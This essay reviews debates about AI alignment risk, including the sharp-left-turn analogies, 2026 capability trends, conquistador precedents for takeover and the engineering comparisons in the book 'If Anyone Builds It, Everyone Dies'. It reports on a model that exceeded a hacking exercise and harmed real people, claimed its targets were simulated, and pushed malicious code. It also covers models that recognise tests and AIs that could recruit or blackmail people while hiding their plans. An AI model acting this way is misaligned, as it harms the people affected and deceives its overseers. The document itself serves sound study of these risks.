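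Byrnes replaces evolution with an imagined demigod called Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago. She wanted them to reproduce successfully, so she gave them sensible drives and tested them in Africa. When she returns today, she finds that people have invented ice cream, birth control and video games, and now live in a world she never tested them in. This analogy fits AI training better because Ev writes the rewards, as a developer does, and leaves the learning to each brain. It also removes Pope's objection about culture, since Byrnes expects Ev to be even more surprised if she comes back after another 100,000 years.

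Unlike a developer, who can supervise an AI as it learns, Ev was away the whole time. Byrnes accepts that close supervision could make a big difference, though he doubts people will keep up with AIs that make discovery after discovery. He also sets out the optimists' case that alignment could extend further than abilities. For instance, he has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. On this view, if an AI learns preferences like that, they can guide it in situations far beyond its present skills. Byrnes worries that such a preference might not survive once the AI's concepts and options have changed. He would bet on a transition that takes longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, so the left turn he expects is less sharp than Soares's.

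### Capabilities in 2026

Byrnes noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself, though he warned that this might already be out of date. An OpenAI model has since done so by solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user guesses that the model was Astra 6.2 or an internal model that shared its pretraining.

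This result supports Soares's claim that abilities can extend well beyond the examples in training. It is weaker evidence that AI has the general judgment Byrnes described, because mathematics is the field where proof checkers can supply that judgment. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", including overestimates of how new an idea is.

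AIs are now doing AI research, which is the first of Pope's two routes. According to Mowshowitz, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Neither figure looks like the flatline or "FOOM" that Yudkowsky predicted. He could answer that he was predicting what would happen when an AI fully redesigns itself, which goes far beyond speeding up a company's research.

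A sharper break appears in OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster.

The cause may be fairly ordinary. The same forum user, gw, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Fixing this would have released two years of human research together with computing power that was already available. That would be a small version of the mechanism Pope described, in which a bottleneck disappears and stored-up progress arrives all at once, but the gain would be nowhere near a factor of a billion.

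Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from later training with rewards. The Swedish site Techkoll (2026) reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* that two capability indices show no break matching the one in the loss data, and that METR has only a tentative explanation for the mismatch. Progress on other measures had already sped up before February. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, driven by models trained to reason at length.

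### Whether alignment kept up

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

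In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. This supports Soares's point that correct answers to moral questions are weak evidence about what a system will do. The behaviour isn't a sharp left turn, since the model was doing a hacking task it had been given, and the researchers could study the failure afterwards.

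According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. Pope's side can cite this as a case where behavior improved from one model to the next. The improvement is the opposite of what happened at OpenMind, if the tests reflect how the models behave outside them.

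That condition is in doubt. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved through better training or because they recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested affected a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for earlier models. Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

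The problem affects more than one model. A study in METR's *Notes* compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two apart, often because something in the setting looks fake. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. In a December 2026 post on the same work, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI writes that "Alignment is not solved".

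Pope can fairly say that capabilities rose quickly in 2026 without every alignment method failing at once, and that newer models behaved better in tests than Mythos 5 did. Soares can reply that OpenMind's results also looked good until the end, and that developers now have less reason to trust good results than they did when he wrote. He said in 2022 that passing some capability threshold without a sharp left turn might change his mind, but he never named the threshold. Solving a problem as famous as Navier–Stokes seems a reasonable candidate.

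## Conquests and engineering disasters in the 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could neither beat an AI with strange goals and great abilities in a fight nor fix its faults before it became too strong to fight. There is some historical evidence on both points.

Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", argues that a superintelligence would defeat us by means we can't predict. AI Frontiers reports that the book compares a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess engine that is sure to beat any human even though nobody can predict its moves. But chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, so a war between societies that had never met is a better test of this claim. The Spanish conquest of Mexico is the most famous example.

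### Cortés and his allies

Guns did not always prevail in the Spanish conquest of Mexico, although the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking said in an episode with MIRI's chief executive that a group with swords will always lose to a group with guns. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) recounts in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* how Cortés then took the emperor hostage and ruled the capital, Tenochtitlan, through him. The expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice its size came to arrest Cortés. He defeated it in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. But in mid-1520 the people of the capital rebelled, and the Spaniards, despite their guns, had to fight their way out at night with heavy losses.

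They took shelter in Tlaxcala, where people were already considering rebellion against the Aztecs, and started a general uprising. Kokotajlo says that for the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and the ranges are wide, but even with the fewest allies, the Spaniards made up only about 1% of the attacking army.

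Smallpox had also arrived in 1520. It killed people on every side, including Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out, and nobody knows how the siege would have gone without it. Kokotajlo's third case suggests that a small force could win without an epidemic. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean at about the same time without such help, though these ports amounted to much less than an empire.

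Kokotajlo was arguing against the idea that a conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading some history books had not changed his overall opinion. Cortés's allies support Kokotajlo's argument, because Cortés could exploit an existing quarrel and never had to match the Aztec army himself. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of their allies too. An AI might find helpers in a similar way. AI Frontiers mentions paying, persuading and blackmailing people, and a government might welcome an AI's help against a rival.

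The conquest of Mexico gives less support to the claim that the losers could not see what was coming. By the final siege, the Aztecs had known about Spanish guns and horses for well over a year, and they still lost. The example also comes from a list of successful conquests. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, took about 300 men into Florida eight years later, and only four came back. Kokotajlo's cases show that a small force can sometimes take over a large society, but not how often such attempts succeed, and he says the cases don't prove anything about AI.

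### How a reactor ran away

According to *IABIED Book Review*, a blogger's summary of the book and its critics, Chapter 10 compares AI alignment with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, and describes the 1986 Chernobyl explosion in detail.

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. After n rounds the reaction is kⁿ times as strong, so power holds steady when k is 1, falls when k is lower and grows when k is higher. If every neutron came out immediately, k = 1.01 would multiply the power about 21,000 times in a thousand rounds, which would take a second or less. Operators can control a reactor only because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.65% for uranium-235, come out seconds late. As long as k exceeds 1 by less than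 that share, the reaction can't grow without the late neutrons, which slows it down. Above that level, power can rise faster than anyone can react.

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type cooled by water that also absorbed neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons, so boiling sped up the reaction, which boiled more water. On the night of the accident, the staff were preparing a safety test, and power fell much lower than they had planned. As the college slides *Nuclear Reactors* explain, reducing power lets xenon-135, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, build up. To keep the reactor running, the operators pulled out most of the control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. When they pressed the emergency button, the rods started to go back in together. But the graphite sections at the rods' lower ends pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly sped up the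 reaction there, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw four "curses" from the accident: the reaction was too fast for people to keep up with, it fed on itself, its safe range was narrow, and its parts interacted in complicated ways. They think AI has all four. It can act faster than its overseers and might improve itself, perhaps after only a small step beyond a safe and useful system. The narrow margin is the weakest part of the comparison, because physicists can calculate it for a reactor, but for AI it is a conjecture. Their comparison with computer security adds an opponent who looks for flaws the designers missed.

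Chernobyl is a poor example of immature science, because the physics was well understood. A commenter under one of Yudkowsky's essays, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, writes that at least two people had described in classified reports how an RBMK reactor could explode in the circumstances of the accident. The authorities thought a technical fix was too expensive, so the manuals told operators to stay away from the danger zone. But the control system did not display the key number, and staff had to calculate it on a computer in another building. If this account is right, understanding the physics did not prevent the accident, because the people who knew of the danger could not get the reactor changed.

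### Alchemy

In chapter 11 Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers don't even have a theory, and they compare the field to alchemy. They cite Elon Musk's proposal to make an AI that seeks truth and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's assurance that AI can be "superintelligent and submissive". Neither man explains how to put the trait into a network. They also criticize OpenAI's plan to have AIs solve the alignment problem, and note that almost everyone on the team has left.

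Yudkowsky allows a more polite comparison, to the metallurgists of earlier centuries, who found by experiment which alloys worked but could not predict the metal's crystal structure. This comparison is also more hopeful, because people built railways with metal made that way. But metallurgists could usually throw away a bad batch and try again.

*IABIED Book Review* also reports the objection that neural networks don't break the way rockets do. Swapping a rocket's fuel tank with a fin destroys the rocket, whereas swapping two nearby layers of a network often makes little difference. Developers can add or remove some abilities by adding or subtracting numbers inside the network, and larger networks often become more robust. This is a good reason not to expect an AI to fail because of one faulty part. But the book is about a different kind of failure, in which a network keeps working well while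 it pursues the wrong goal.

### The first critical try

The book's space probes illustrate what *AGI Ruin* calls the "first critical try", meaning the first attempt at which a mistake would be fatal. Engineers can test a probe on Earth, but they can't reach it after launch. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, discusses two cases, one of which is the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982, NASA sent the lander new software to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive the corrections NASA had planned to send if something went wrong.

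Mars Observer flew for eleven months and went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had tests, experience from earlier probes and an excellent understanding of physics, but no test on Earth could reproduce eleven months without gravity. Yudkowsky argues that going from AIs that can't overpower us to one that can is a much bigger change than going from a vacuum chamber to space.

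In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, alignment researcher Boaz Barak replies that there is no single launch. He points out that AI abilities have grown quickly but continuously, and that companies keep releasing systems into the real world. He expects increasingly large failures long before one could kill everyone, and he expects people to have better AI to help them respond. He argues that warnings would be absent only if every generation of AI hid its intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. If things go badly, he thinks it will be because we "had many shots and missed them all".

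Yudkowsky answered in the comments that moving gradually from a situation where you can learn from your mistakes to one where "failure kills the observer" does not remove the difference between them. Another commenter said that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of setting need not matter. But a machine gains nothing by breaking down in Australia, whereas an AI that wants power gains a lot by behaving well until it can win. Yudkowsky's own comparison is lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

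A further reply to Barak makes the problem more precise by supposing that AIs can reliably hide their plans above some level of ability, X, but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can study dishonest AIs only below X, where the AIs are bad at hiding their plans, and must hope their methods still work at Y. The scenario requires the AIs to be patient enough to wait, perhaps for a later model to act. Barak doubts they would care that much about what their successors achieve.

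Soares doesn't find today's helpful chatbots reassuring, because an AI with the wrong goal can fit its training just as well as one with the right goal. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he focuses on odd failures, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions even though they say, if asked, that the person should get some sleep.

Much of this dispute is about what we can learn in advance. Paul Christiano complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky slides from saying that we must succeed on the first critical try to saying that experiments beforehand teach us nothing. Yudkowsky rejects the second claim in his 2026 essay. NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes, but not enough. But as Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, wrote in the comments, this leaves open how much preparation with weaker AIs would reduce the danger. Marks thinks it could reduce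 it substantially. The Mars Observer example can't settle that question, because it is evidence about the gap between a test chamber and space, and nobody has measured the gap between weak AIs and strong ones.

The Mythos 5 incident was the kind of visible warning that Barak expects, though models' growing skill at recognizing tests would make Yudkowsky's gap harder to cross. Visible failures don't guarantee a correction, however. Barak agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about one of their examples, leaded fuel. Manufacturers began selling it in the 1920s, although people had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and most countries took more than half a century to get rid of it. In chapter 12, "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people are similarly playing down the danger of AI. They report that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, tells governments that the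 chance of AI destroying humanity is at least 10%, though he has said he thinks it is above 50%.

### The projects that worked

Barak also complains that the book describes reactors and spacecraft that failed but never mentions the many that worked. Viking 1 is a good example because it was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it succeeded. The lander operated for six years before the bad update. Viking 2 landed safely a few weeks after Viking 1. A list of disasters shows that careful people can fail on a first try, but to estimate how often they do, you would have to choose the projects without knowing how they turned out.

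Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line, the French border forts that failed to stop Germany in 1940, as an example of a country that got only one try. One reader pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked.

The first full test of an atomic bomb succeeded in 1945, but nine years later the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because the designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. First attempts seem to go well when people understand the process in detail, but even experts can be badly wrong about one part of it. Yudkowsky agrees that understanding is important. He says good engineers succeed mainly by attempting only what their science shows to be feasible, and that they would refuse to build a superintelligence today. It seems to me that selective use of examples weakens this part of the engineering argument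 least, since it depends on how little we understand AI and not on how many past projects ended in disaster.

Other technologies became safe through failure. Flying, for example, is now very safe because investigators spent decades learning from plane crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, because those crashes left people alive to learn from them. Feared disasters that never happened are a stronger objection to their argument. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, because they feared creating dangerous organisms. They later resumed the experiments under strict rules, which they relaxed as the work proved safer than they had feared. This shows that experts can overestimate a danger, but also that a pause need not end a science. And no historical sample can include a disaster that killed everyone, so we can infer little from the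 absence of one about how likely it is.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use selected examples to argue for hope. They note that humanity avoided nuclear war and dealt with the damage to the ozone layer, and they compare the effort needed now with the Allied mobilization in the Second World War, which they say cost far more than halting AI would. But governments avoided nuclear war after building thousands of weapons, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want them to stop before anyone builds a superintelligence. The ozone treaty came after scientists had measured the damage, and industry could develop substitutes for the chemicals responsible. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, is less hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, partly because companies have already spent billions on AI and fear missing out.
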